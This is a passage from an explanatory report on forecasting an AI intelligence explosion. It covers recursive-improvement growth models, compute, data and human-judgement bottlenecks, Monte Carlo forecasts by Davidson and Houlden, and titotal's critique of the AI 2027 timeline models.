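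The delay τ limits how fast a gain can grow, though it doesn't affect whether R is above 1. The growth rate can't exceed ln(R)/τ, however much research is under way. With a six-month delay, the effect of a small improvement takes at least six months to double if R is 2, and at least 3.6 years if R is 1.1. More spending raises the baseline pace, but in the basic model it leaves R unchanged. Rapid progress is therefore weak evidence of self-sustaining acceleration, and a process whose R has just passed 1 can look ordinary.

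Burtsev ran the model with capability starting at 0 and a limit of 1. He placed artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly broad human-level competence, at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8, and set the pace so that without any feedback, AGI would arrive in 2050.

| Recursive gain | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 21 | 53 |
| 3 | 13 | 12 |
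| 6 | 8 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

With a gain of 0.5, R never gets above 1, yet superintelligence still arrives about 22 years earlier than with no feedback. Even in the fastest scenario, R falls below 1 near the limit because improvements become extremely hard to find. Burtsev presents these runs as illustrations rather than forecasts, since no one has directly measured the gain or the hardness.

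The results also depend on the shape he assumed for f(x). He made research productivity proportional to the square of the remaining distance to the limit, but no one has the data to choose between that and making it proportional to the distance itself. With the second choice, and AGI still 24 years away, the gap between AGI and superintelligence without feedback would be 32 years instead of 72.

Under this model, measuring R inside one company may also not be enough. Suppose two laboratories each have an R of 0.7 on their own, but each also gains 0.4 from the other's improvements, through published papers or staff who change jobs. Together they have an R of 1.1. Acceleration could then sustain itself across the industry even if each company's internal figures indicated that it would fade.

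### Which claims survive a change of scale

Computer chess has progressed linearly in Elo points but exponentially in the odds of winning. Every claim that progress is "accelerating" depends in the same way on the measure used. If one measure grows doubly exponentially, its logarithm grows exponentially, and the logarithm of that logarithm grows linearly. A critic and a believer could therefore both be right about the same systems if they used different measures.

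Burtsev's threshold has the same limitation. When R is exactly 1, the logarithm of capability rises at a constant rate, so there is no acceleration on that scale. But capability itself grows exponentially, gaining more every year.

Ord shows that singular growth depends less on the choice of measure. If A passes every finite level before some date, so does its logarithm. The same holds for any two measures where unlimited growth in one implies unlimited growth in the other, so a forecaster looking for a singularity should reach the same answer with Elo or odds. Claims about dates, such as when an AI system will first do a given job unaided, also don't depend on how capability is measured. Nor do generation times, because a clock can measure them.

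Algorithmic efficiency is a less arbitrary measure than a test score, but it could grow explosively without intelligence doing the same. Much recent progress came from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Ord doubts that unlimited compute would make today's methods good at tasks whose answers can't be checked this way.

Some measures can reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. For example, when the percentage of answers an AI system gets right reaches 100, the average time it works before making a mistake becomes infinite. This infinity comes from the choice of measure, much as the apparent singularity at the edge of a black hole comes from the choice of coordinates.

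Ord thinks METR's *time horizon* is somewhat like this. It measures the length of task, by how long humans take to do it, that an AI system completes half the time. A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on tasks like those in the test, but it might still learn slowly from experience or lack creativity.

Even with a good scale, researchers can measure f(A) only near the current level, but whether the integral converges depends on f(A) at every level up to infinity. Returns could rise or fall later, so an elasticity above 1 today is some evidence for an explosion but doesn't confirm one, and an elasticity below 1 doesn't rule one out. Growth rates can also keep rising without ever leading to a singularity. For example, if capability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 the next and 30 the month after, and the pattern continued, it would multiply about 310-fold within a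 year but would never become infinite in finite time.

Ord also suggests tracking how the elasticity changes and how far the generation time can fall. He thinks it may be worth requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times for pretraining and for later training on checkable tasks. Such reports would be useful even if the curve never changed shape. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speed-up then stayed constant, each year would still bring as much progress as humans alone would make in a decade.

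## Compute, data and human judgement as bottlenecks

Most growth equations for AI self-improvement treat research effort as a single quantity that AI systems can supply in any amount. Research also needs chips to run experiments, data to train on and, for now, people to do what AI systems can't. Suppose a laboratory has enough chips to test 100 ideas a month. If its AI workforce grows from ten researchers to 10,000, it will have far more ideas to choose from, but it will still test only 100 a month. The extra researchers help only if they pick better ideas or find ways to test them using fewer chips.

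The mismatch could be very large. In the policy paper *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, estimate how many AI researchers one company could run. OpenAI's chips can generate about 10^13 tokens a day, and AI models produce roughly 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person a working day. That implies 20 million AI researchers, give or take a factor of ten, whereas leading companies employ thousands of human ones. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would need no more compute to run than today's. It also assumes that every chip now answering customers' questions would run AI researchers instead, which would leave none of those chips free for experiments.

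### How far labour can replace compute

Economists often describe the trade-off between two inputs with a *constant-elasticity production function*. For AI research it is

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is research effort, K is the compute available for experiments, L is the combined labour of people and AI systems, and γ is the weight on compute. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace the other. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, a laboratory that minimises its costs will use σ per cent more compute per researcher. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

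The table shows how much research effort grows when labour increases and compute doesn't, if both start at 1 and have equal weight.

| σ | Labour up 1,000-fold | Labour up 1,000,000-fold | Limit with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 266-fold | 250,000-fold | None |
| 1 | 32-fold | 1,000-fold | None |
| 0.8 | 8.3-fold | 14-fold | 16-fold |
| 0.5 | 2.0-fold | 2.0-fold | 2-fold |
| 0.1 | 1.08-fold | 1.08-fold | 1.08-fold |

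Economists call compute and labour substitutes when their elasticity of substitution, σ, is above 1, and complements when it is below 1. If they are complements and compute is fixed, research effort has a limit that no amount of labour can exceed. Adding labour could still give a laboratory a large one-time boost if σ is 0.8, but almost none if it is 0.1.

Whitfill and Wu worked out what each case means for self-improvement. When σ is above 1, AI research accelerates under the usual condition that *r*, the returns to software research, exceeds 1. When σ is 1, only labour's share of *r* counts, and Ho and Whitfill's estimates for this simple case all fell below 1. When σ is below 1, progress accelerates only if ideas get so much easier to find as algorithms improve that a human team of constant size would speed up without help from AI. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

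### Two readings of the same data

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared research compute per employee with wages relative to the price of compute. When relative wages rose by 1 per cent, companies used about 2.6 per cent more compute per employee. This gives a σ of 2.58, well above 1, which implies that labour and compute are good substitutes.

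They then tried a version of the model in which research depends on the number of experiments near the scale of the leading models. That number is

E = x × (research compute / training compute)

where x allows for learning from smaller experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full scale is informative enough, x is 1,000. Better algorithms don't raise E, because they increase the effective compute of the leading training run by the same proportion as that of the experiments. This version gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

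The two versions disagree because they use prices that moved in opposite directions relative to wages. Calculations became much cheaper, but leading training runs grew so quickly that a frontier-scale experiment became more expensive. Companies meanwhile spent a growing share of their money on compute. If compute is measured in calculations, they were buying more of something that had become cheaper, as buyers do when one input can replace another. Measuring it in experiments means they were spending more on something that had become more expensive, as buyers do when they can't manage without it.

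One test favours the second version. Adding training compute to the statistical model drastically changes the estimate of σ, which shouldn't happen if calculations were the right measure. But the second version also relies more heavily on the weakest data. No company publishes its research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed. Josh You's estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, is that OpenAI's research compute that year was nine times its training compute, which makes the ratio 27 times higher than Whitfill and Wu assumed. A wrong ratio would have little effect on the estimate of σ if the true ratio were constant, but it could make the estimate badly wrong if the true ratio had changed over the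 decade.

The first version's result also depends on how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculated them another way, σ fell to 0.89, which they describe as qualitatively similar although it is below the threshold of 1. The difference may not matter much in practice. A σ slightly below 1 rules out endless acceleration, but with the equal weights used in the table, the limit at 0.89 would be around a 300-fold increase in research.

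Neither version has been tested under conditions close to those that matter for forecasting self-improvement. Compute per employee rose throughout the period, whereas a huge AI workforce on a fixed stock of chips would cut compute per researcher by a factor of thousands. A formula that fits the rise may not describe such a large fall.

### Cheaper experiments and gains that need scale

People who expect labour to replace compute argue that a large workforce would waste fewer experiments because it could think longer about each design, catch errors before a run starts and abandon hopeless runs early. Chan and colleagues add that in some situations AI systems can already predict better than experts which research ideas will succeed, and that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small training runs. Laboratories might also shift to research that needs little compute, or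 to improvements they can find by reasoning alone.

In Whitfill and Wu's second version, an improvement in extrapolation gives only a one-time increase in the number of experiments researchers can run. If they learn to rely on tests at a ten-thousandth of full scale instead of a thousandth, they can run ten times as many, but the number then stops growing again. To sustain an acceleration, AI systems would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

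The main counterargument is that some gains appear only at scale, as the transformer's largest ones did, so small tests would miss them. A fixed amount of training compute could also stop better algorithms from raising capability. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which capability is min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 1,000, raising A from 500 to 1,000 doubles capability, but raising it further does nothing unless T also rises.

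Even with plentiful chips, laboratories would have to wait for results, since the longest training runs take three months or more. Chan and colleagues suggest that a laboratory could repeatedly improve one model after its main training instead of starting again, though nobody knows how far this can improve a model. They call the evidence on compute mixed, and think an explosion driven by software alone is impossible if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the leading training runs.

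### When the data run out

Unlike compute shortages, data shortages depend on the subject. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. People may also struggle to write useful examples for systems that are better than they are. In mathematics and programming, laboratories get around this by training models on problems whose answers a computer can check. AI agents can test changes to a training program in a similar way, but in biology, getting an answer may require a slow, expensive experiment that gives an unclear result.

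Researchers disagree about how much past progress came from data. Beren Millidge, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, argues that most algorithmic progress is really data progress. Some of it came from filtering web text, which laboratories can't repeat for the same gain. Some came from material for later training, such as exercises and simulated workplaces, which AI systems could help produce. Ho and colleagues argued that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data, in which case a data shortage would matter less. If Millidge is right, the outlook depends on whether AI systems can make good training material for subjects where answers are hard to check.

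### Work that only people can do

If AI systems can do most research tasks but not all of them, human labour is another input that doesn't grow. Simply counting researchers hides this problem, so Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, divides research into tasks that AI systems either can or can't do. The tasks are complements, with a σ of 0.61 between one task and another. Even with unlimited AI labour, total research can't exceed what people alone would produce by more than a factor of

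1 / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

where α is the share of tasks that AI can do. The limit is about sixfold when AI can do half the tasks, 370-fold at 90 per cent and 130,000-fold at 99 per cent. If no task could make up for any other (a σ of zero), the limits would be only 2, 10 and 100, because automation would do no more than let people concentrate on the tasks that remain.

So acceleration in this model doesn't require full automation, as long as the human share of the work shrinks quickly enough. To estimate how quickly it shrinks, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon and the spread of human working times on METR's tasks. Each doubling of the horizon would automate about 60 per cent of the remaining human work. By this estimate, the rate at which the limit rises is 3.45 on a scale like that of *r*, where 1 is the threshold for acceleration. AI systems must also become more efficient at tasks they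 can already do, and the figure for that is only 1.07. The ranges for both figures extend below 1. Both conditions hold in 49 per cent of simulated cases, but Tadepalli warns that this share is not a probability of an explosion. The model also leaves out compute for experiments.

The estimate assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder to automate. That seems reasonable for programming but doubtful for judgement. Deciding which of ten projects should get most of next year's compute might take an experienced researcher an hour, yet be harder to automate than a month of coding. If much of the remaining human work is like this, a longer time horizon will remove less of it than Tadepalli calculates.

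Direct evidence about research judgement, often called taste, is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study by Chenglei Si and colleagues in which AI-generated research ideas were rated highly compared with human ones, and another by Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra that found AI systems weak at both choosing research and carrying it out. In a test by Anthropic, the company's Claude Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for its 2025 models. Although Anthropic was testing its own product, the result is evidence against treating taste as something AI systems inherently lack. AI systems also still fail at some of the work of carrying out research. Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-6 can't complete some debugging tasks that experienced researchers finish in hours or days.

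### Growth spurts

AI systems will probably improve some parts of model training much sooner than others. Cunningham and colleagues show how this can produce an acceleration that later stalls, which they call a *growth spurt*. Suppose training needs two procedures, whose compute costs add up. Overall efficiency, A, then depends on the efficiency of each procedure according to

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

and AI systems can improve only A₂. The effect of a 1 per cent gain in A₂ on overall efficiency equals the second procedure's share of the total compute. If each procedure starts with half, the effect is 0.5 per cent. After a tenfold improvement in A₂, the second procedure takes only 9 per cent of the compute, so another 1 per cent gain adds just 0.09 per cent to overall efficiency. The feedback from AI to better AI weakens by the same proportion, and overall efficiency never doubles.

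The spurt can be much larger if AI systems can improve the procedure that takes most of the compute. If A₂ initially takes 99 per cent of the compute, a hundredfold improvement in it raises overall efficiency about 50-fold, and improving A₂ alone can never raise it more than 100-fold. Anyone measuring progress during that rise could reasonably conclude that self-improvement had taken off. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results take little compute to check, such as making a trained model run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model, where a fair test takes a lot. They therefore want laboratories to record which algorithms AI-assisted research is improving. Those records could reveal that a spurt was ending before the overall rate of progress slowed, and could also reveal whether AI systems had begun to improve the procedure that was limiting overall progress.

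### Narrow and broad capabilities

AI research could also keep accelerating without much effect outside the field. In Cunningham and colleagues' model of narrow and broad capabilities, better algorithms increase both, but only the narrow capabilities feed back into the search for better algorithms. Broad capabilities, which raise economic output, can stagnate without slowing this feedback loop.

Whether broad capabilities also accelerate depends on how much they gain from each improvement in algorithmic efficiency, and whether that gain shrinks. If efficiency grows twice as fast next year, but each 1 per cent improvement adds half as much to broad capabilities, they will grow at the same rate as before. If each 1 per cent adds less than half as much, their growth will slow while AI research speeds up.

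AI research could speed up while progress in management or medicine stays slow, if scaling and checkable tasks are enough to make AI systems superhuman at optimising algorithms but other kinds of work need data that nobody has. A search for better scores on narrow tests might still turn up a learning method that works in every field. But forecasters who see algorithms improving explosively shouldn't assume that the economy will grow explosively too.

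### The slower loop through money and chips

All these bottlenecks depend on a fixed supply of chips and data, but that supply won't stay fixed over several years. More capable AI systems bring in more revenue, which developers can use to buy more chips and data and build still more capable systems. This feedback loop can operate through the whole economy or through the revenue of one company. It depends on broad capabilities, so faster progress in a narrow area would do little to strengthen it.

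Cunningham and colleagues show that progress accelerates if the strengths of three feedback loops add up to more than 1: better algorithms, spending on training compute and data, and spending on compute for research. Suppose, as an invented example, that the algorithm loop has a strength of 0.7, so it would fade on its own. If 1 per cent more capability raises revenue by 0.5 per cent, and 1 per cent more training compute and data raises capability by 0.4 per cent, the training loop has a strength of 0.2 (0.5 × 0.4). If the research compute loop also has a strength of 0.2, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates. Nobody has measured most of the elasticities that a real calculation would need.

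Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine this loop with one in which progress in each field of research helps the others. In their simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5 per cent of research in other sectors makes growth singular within six years. The result holds despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. A small amount of automation elsewhere could therefore matter a great deal when the loops reinforce one another.

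There is more evidence for the loop inside AI companies than in the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year. However, investors provide most of the money these companies spend, so for now the loop depends on expectations as much as on sales. A loss of investor confidence could weaken it even if the technology kept improving. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives by Ivan Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three.

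Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* puts the chance that a feedback loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. These estimates are judgements backed by qualitative argument, but their order is informative because the two hardware loops, which are rated more likely to sustain acceleration, are also slower. Laboratories can put a better AI system to work on research almost immediately, while better hardware usually has to wait for years of manufacturing and construction, as Chan and colleagues point out. A shortage of compute could therefore stop a software acceleration within months, and a slower acceleration driven by hardware could still follow over the next decade.

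New chips might not relieve the shortage of experiments, though. The world's AI computing capacity has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If a laboratory uses that growth to expand both its research compute and its leading training run 3.3-fold, it can run as many frontier-scale experiments as before, by Whitfill and Wu's measure.

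## Turning uncertain inputs into probabilities

A growth equation gives one forecast for each set of inputs. Forecasters who don't know the inputs often run the equation thousands of times with different values and count how often each outcome occurs, a method known as Monte Carlo simulation. If AI progress at least triples in 5,700 of 10,000 runs, they report a probability of 57 per cent. This is a good estimate of how likely that outcome is in reality only if the equation is roughly right and the forecasters drew each input value about as often as the evidence warrants.

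### A simulation in four lines

Davidson and Houlden's simulation for Forethought starts when AI systems take over all the research at one company. The company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, so research labour rises 900-fold. The stock of chips stays fixed, and nobody pauses the work to check its safety or legality. Each run begins by drawing four numbers at random.

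| Input | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2-fold | 8-fold | 32-fold |
| Returns to software research, *r* | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of AI progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Effect of extra parallel labour, *p* | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The last input, *p*, is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when labour doubles. If *p* is 0.3, doubling labour makes progress 23 per cent faster.

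Davidson and Houlden draw *r*, *p* and the speed-up from log-uniform distributions, which give equal probability to ranges whose endpoints have the same ratio, so the speed-up is as likely to fall between 2 and 4 as between 16 and 32. They draw the distance to the ceiling from a uniform distribution, but each year of distance represents a tenfold gain in effective compute, so the possible gain is also log-uniform.

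They measure software by how much research the same chips can do with it, and assume that it has recently doubled every three months. An eightfold speed-up therefore makes the first doubling take about 11 days. The program then repeats three steps:

1. Double the level of software and add the doubling time to the clock.
2. Multiply the doubling time by 2^(p(1/r − 1)), which shortens it if *r* is above 1 and lengthens it if *r* is below 1.
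3. Reduce *r* by a fixed amount, chosen so that *r* reaches zero at the ceiling.

Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to compute. Since software alone has to supply both halves, a "year of AI progress" in their results takes eight doublings of software instead of four. When every input is set to its middle value, the ceiling is 88 doublings away. The doublings get slightly faster until the fifteenth, when *r* drops below 1, and then slow down. Software doubles 35 times in the first year, which equals about 4.4 years of AI progress.

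Across all the runs, at least three years of progress fit into one year 57 per cent of the time, and at least ten years of progress did so 18 per cent of the time. For four months, the figures are 41 and 12 per cent. Davidson and Houlden round these to 60, 20, 40 and 10 per cent, and say that nobody should take more than one significant figure seriously. Fitting ten years of progress into one year is much rarer than fitting three because the ceiling has to be at least ten years of progress away, which happens in only 60 per cent of draws, and *r* has to stay high for most of that distance.

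### Where the middle values come from

Estimates of the initial speed-up rest mostly on opinion. Davidson and Houlden cite a survey of five researchers whose overall guesses imply about a tenfold speed-up in software progress. The same researchers' separate estimates for each source of the speed-up imply a 28-fold increase. A simple production function gives 15-fold. Davidson and Houlden chose a middle value of 8, lower than all three estimates, partly because weaker AI systems might have made the easiest improvements before full automation.

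The middle value of *r*, 1.2, comes from a series of adjustments to 1.4, the estimate for computer vision. The first three are the same kinds of adjustment that Eth and Davidson make. They raise *r* to 2.8 for new abilities, raise it to 4 for improvements after the main training run, and lower it to 3 for the fixed stock of chips. A cut to 1.7 then allows for the possibility that past researchers kept finding easy gains each time hardware grew, and the last cut, to 1.2, allows for improvements getting harder to find before full automation arrives.

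Each step seems reasonable, but a small change to one step can change the result noticeably. The doubling from 1.4 to 2.8 is a compromise between estimates of a factor of 1.7 from machine-learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity. If the other steps stay the same, using 1.7 lowers the final *r* to 1.0 and using 2.5 raises it to 1.5. With ranges of the same relative width, the chance that progress initially accelerates is 51 per cent using 1.7 and 68 per cent using 2.5.

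### Why ignorance doesn't pick a distribution

Suppose a forecaster accepts that *r* lies between 0.4 and 3.6 and has no other information about it. Treating every value as equally likely, which philosophers call the principle of indifference, gives different probabilities depending on which quantity the forecaster applies it to.

| Quantity spread evenly over its range | Median *r* | Chance that *r* is above 1 |
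|---|---|---|
| log *r* | 1.2 | 58 per cent |
| *r* | 2.0 | 81 per cent |
| 1/*r* | 0.72 | 32 per cent |

All three quantities are natural choices. 1/*r* is the number of times cumulative research has to double for efficiency to double once. Someone who knows nothing about *r* also knows nothing about 1/*r*, yet an even spread over 1/*r* puts most of the probability on low values of *r*. The choice also affects the main result. In a rough recalculation of Davidson and Houlden's simulation, the chance that three years of progress fit into one is nearly 80 per cent with an even spread over *r* and about a third with an even spread over 1/*r*.

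The mathematician Richard von Mises used a mixture of wine and water to illustrate the same problem. If all you know is that neither liquid is more than three times as plentiful as the other, spreading probability evenly over the ratio of wine to water gives a different probability for the same claim about the mixture than spreading it evenly over the ratio of water to wine.

The log-uniform distribution has one advantage in that it gives the same answer for *r* and 1/*r*, but it still needs endpoints, and indifference doesn't determine them. If the range started at 0.2 instead of 0.4, the chance that *r* is above 1 would fall from 58 to 44 per cent. Indifference could also be applied to other quantities. Davidson and Houlden draw *r* and *p* separately and derive β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, from those two. They tentatively defend this on the grounds that the best data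 are about *r*, but admit that someone could reasonably draw β instead.

Their defence suggests that it is better to choose among the three distributions by median. The distributions disagree mainly because their medians differ, so evidence that the median is near 1.2 counts against the other two. Once the median is fixed, the shape of the distribution hardly matters. A bell curve on a logarithmic scale with the same median, and a 90 per cent chance of lying between 0.4 and 3.6, gives a 61 per cent probability of acceleration instead of 58. That probability therefore depends mostly on the chain of adjustments that produced 1.2, and the thousands of random draws add no evidence.

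### Precision and guesswork

When Davidson posted the Forethought paper on an online forum, one reader objected that the model was "far more detailed than its inputs are known". The paper estimated that a better basic learning rule could improve on the brain 3- to 30-fold, and the reader asked why the upper end wasn't 300 or three million. The known limits of physics barely constrain the upper end. The reader also worried that people who saw a long paper with equations and a simulation would assume the forecast had solid evidence behind it.

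Davidson replied that the model was only four lines of code, and that the paper was long because he had estimated each input in several ways. Writing the assumptions as code let him see what they implied and let others substitute their own. He conceded that the true uncertainty about the ceiling was much wider than the range he had used. He also removed the word "exactly" from a description of what the paper forecast and added warnings about guesswork.

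After another reader questioned the ceiling, Davidson raised the top of the range for improvement beyond the brain from 10 to 16 orders of magnitude. The chance of three years of progress in one year barely changed. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rose from about 15 to about 25 per cent, and the chance of 15 years in four months rose from almost nothing to about 10 per cent. Extreme outcomes therefore depend heavily on the ceiling, which is the least certain input, while moderate ones depend more on the initial speed-up and *r*.

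The test supports Davidson's case for publishing the code, because without the code nobody could have seen which conclusions depended on the ceiling. It also supports the critic, because readers of the original results would have had little reason to suspect that 15 years of progress in four months was possible. A simulation can show what its inputs imply, but its output looks the same whether those inputs are guesses or measurements.

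Davidson and Houlden also tried two variants of the model. The first allows for the time needed to train each new generation of AI systems, which hardly changes the results. In the second, AI assistance builds up over five years, and the chance of ten years' progress in one year rises to 32 per cent. But they also raised *r* and the distance to the ceiling in this variant, because it starts earlier, when more improvements are left to find. Davidson explained in the discussion that with the original inputs, the gradual build-up would have made progress slower.

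Some assumptions are the same in every run. The model treats compute and labour as moderate substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1, although Whitfill and Wu's two estimates were 2.58 and about zero. It also counts data as part of software. When a reader questioned this, Davidson agreed that it was one of the model's biggest weaknesses. Holding the stock of chips fixed, by contrast, makes the forecast more cautious. Davidson guessed that tripling compute would make the later stages of an explosion two to three times as fast.

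Davidson and Houlden place more trust in a less precise conclusion. They think progress averaged over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as it was, and might be more than ten times as fast, but will not be 30 times as fast without a major change of paradigm. Most of these objections do not refute the first claim if it is taken as a claim about what is possible. The last claim is less secure because the model leaves out paradigm changes.

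### A curve that ignores its starting point

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent. In a supporting simulation, the main forecasters, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, used two methods to estimate when companies would have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that could do a researcher's programming work about 30 times as fast and as cheaply.

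The simpler model extrapolates METR's time horizon, here the length of task that AI systems complete 80 per cent of the time. The horizon starts at 15 minutes and takes 4.5 months to double for the first time. The forecasters gave about 40 per cent probability each to a constant doubling time and to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last. Both versions then add further acceleration from AI systems helping with research.

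The computational physicist titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, derived the equation for the superexponential curve, which the forecasters had described only in words and code:

H(t) = H₀ × (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

Here H₀ is the starting horizon, T₀ is the first doubling time and α is the 10 per cent reduction. The term in the first bracket reaches zero when t equals T₀/α, or 45 months, and the horizon becomes infinite. That date does not depend on H₀, so it is the same whether AI systems start out able to do 15-minute tasks or almost nothing.

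The effect is large well before the horizon becomes infinite. Jurkovic expected a superhuman coder at a horizon of 1.5 months of work, or about 250 hours. Starting from a horizon of 15 minutes, the superexponential curve reaches that point in 29 months, even without AI help. Starting from 15 nanoseconds, which is 60 billion times shorter, would add only 15 months, compared with more than 13 years if the doubling time were constant. When a Reddit user made the same change in the full simulation, the median arrival date moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still mid-2026.

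Changing the target moves the date almost as little. Lifland set his threshold at ten years of work, about 80 times higher than Jurkovic's, but the curve reaches it less than eight months after reaching Jurkovic's. The date depends much more on α. Reducing α from 10 to 5 per cent moves the point where the curve becomes infinite from 45 months to 90. Every run used exactly 10 per cent, so the simulation's range of dates didn't include any uncertainty about α, one of its most important inputs.

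A model can contain an infinity and still work well over a shorter period, as Sandberg argued about growth equations in general. The problem here is that measuring AI systems' capabilities can do little to correct the forecast if it hardly changes when those systems are assumed to be billions of times less capable.

Past data did not favour this curve over others either. When titotal fitted it and another accelerating curve to METR's 11 data points, both matched closely, but by 2030 this curve gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The equation for AI assistance also gave an odd result when run backwards. It implied that AI progress was 66 per cent faster in 2025 than in 2022, while Jurkovic estimated that AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3 to 30 per cent faster.

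The second method, which Lifland and Jurkovic preferred, first estimated when AI systems would match the best human score on RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks. It then added time for the gaps between success on that test and real work. The description included a curve fitted to past scores, but the code instead used a range of dates that each forecaster had entered by hand. Lifland told titotal that the curve had informed those ranges, but Jurkovic's most likely date fell outside the curve's 80 per cent interval.

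### The reply and the later model

Lifland checked the critique before publication and accepted parts of it. He agreed to correct the description, and an updated version in June 2025 included uncertainty about α. But he still considered the model the "least bad" one available for forecasting when advanced AI would arrive. He thought publishing it let people see where the dates came from and gave others something to improve.

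Some readers partly agreed with him. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomes the criticism but finds that in several places it demands too close a match with past data. Another reader had already set the probability of the superexponential curve to about zero when trying out the code, because the curve looked suspicious (*The practical value of flawed models*). Anyone who distrusted the curve could do the same because the forecasters had published their code as well as their dates.

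The strongest objection titotal raised was to people making major life decisions based on such models. Lifland's supporters asked what those people should use instead, since anyone who plans a career or a policy around AI relies on some expectation about its progress, even if they never write it down. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't show that the more elaborate model deserves more trust. When 11 data points can't distinguish between two curves with three parameters each, adding parameters gives the forecasters' judgement more ways to affect the result.

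In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the two methods with a single model that runs from current AI systems to superintelligence. It still extrapolates the time horizon, but against effective compute instead of calendar time, so slower growth in chip supply or slower algorithmic progress makes the forecast dates later. In the April model, the research speed-up followed a preset path towards its value at the superhuman coder milestone. The new model calculates the speed-up from coding labour, compute for experiments and research taste, and accounts for ideas getting harder to find. The project's forecast dates moved later, partly because the new model gives a smaller speed-up before coding is fully automated.

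This structure answers the complaint that the forecast could reach infinity through calendar time alone. But it still allows each doubling of the horizon to need less effective compute than the last, so forecasters must still judge the shape of that curve. It also adds inputs that nobody has measured well, including how quickly research taste improves.

### Allowing for a wrong model

All runs of a Monte Carlo simulation use the same equations, so drawing more values doesn't account for the chance that the equations are wrong. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg set out a correction for this. They pointed out that when a scientific argument concludes that a disaster is extremely unlikely, the chance of a mistake in the argument can be far larger than the risk it calculates. One of their examples was Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in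 1954, which yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 or so because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the explosion.

Their correction is an ordinary rule of probability. If X is the outcome and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a model gives a 60 per cent chance of three years' progress in one year. A forecaster thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the model is sound, and would put the chance of that outcome at 20 per cent without it. The corrected probability is 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 20, or 40 per cent. It would be 52 per cent if the forecaster thought the model had an 80 per cent chance of being sound, and 28 per cent if the forecaster thought it had a 20 per cent chance.

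The fallback figure matters as much as the trust. With trust at one half and no view about the fallback, the corrected probability could be anywhere from 30 to 80 per cent. It could be higher than the model's own figure, because a model's estimate can be too low. For instance, if Byrnes is right that there is a simple and far more efficient learning algorithm yet to be found, Davidson and Houlden's simulation underestimates the chance of very fast progress.

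The correction changes confident forecasts most. Davidson and Houlden's model gives essentially no chance of 30 years' progress in one year. If a forecaster thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the model is badly wrong, and a 5 per cent chance of that much progress if it is, the corrected probability is 0.5 per cent. This is small, but no longer negligible for an event with such large consequences.

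For a model that everyone agrees is simplified, a workable definition of "sound" is that its errors are too small to change the answer to the question at hand. A model might be sound for predicting three years of progress in one year but unsound for predicting 30 years of progress in one year. The forecaster also has to avoid counting the same doubt twice. Davidson and Houlden's 60 per cent already accounts for the possibility that *r* is below 1, but mostly not for the possibility that research can't proceed without more chips.

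### Finding a fallback figure

A fallback can come from another model, from experts or from how often similar events have happened. Another model helps only if its assumptions differ. Two simulations that both use Jones's equation could fail for the same reason, so their agreement should do little to reassure someone who doubts the equation.

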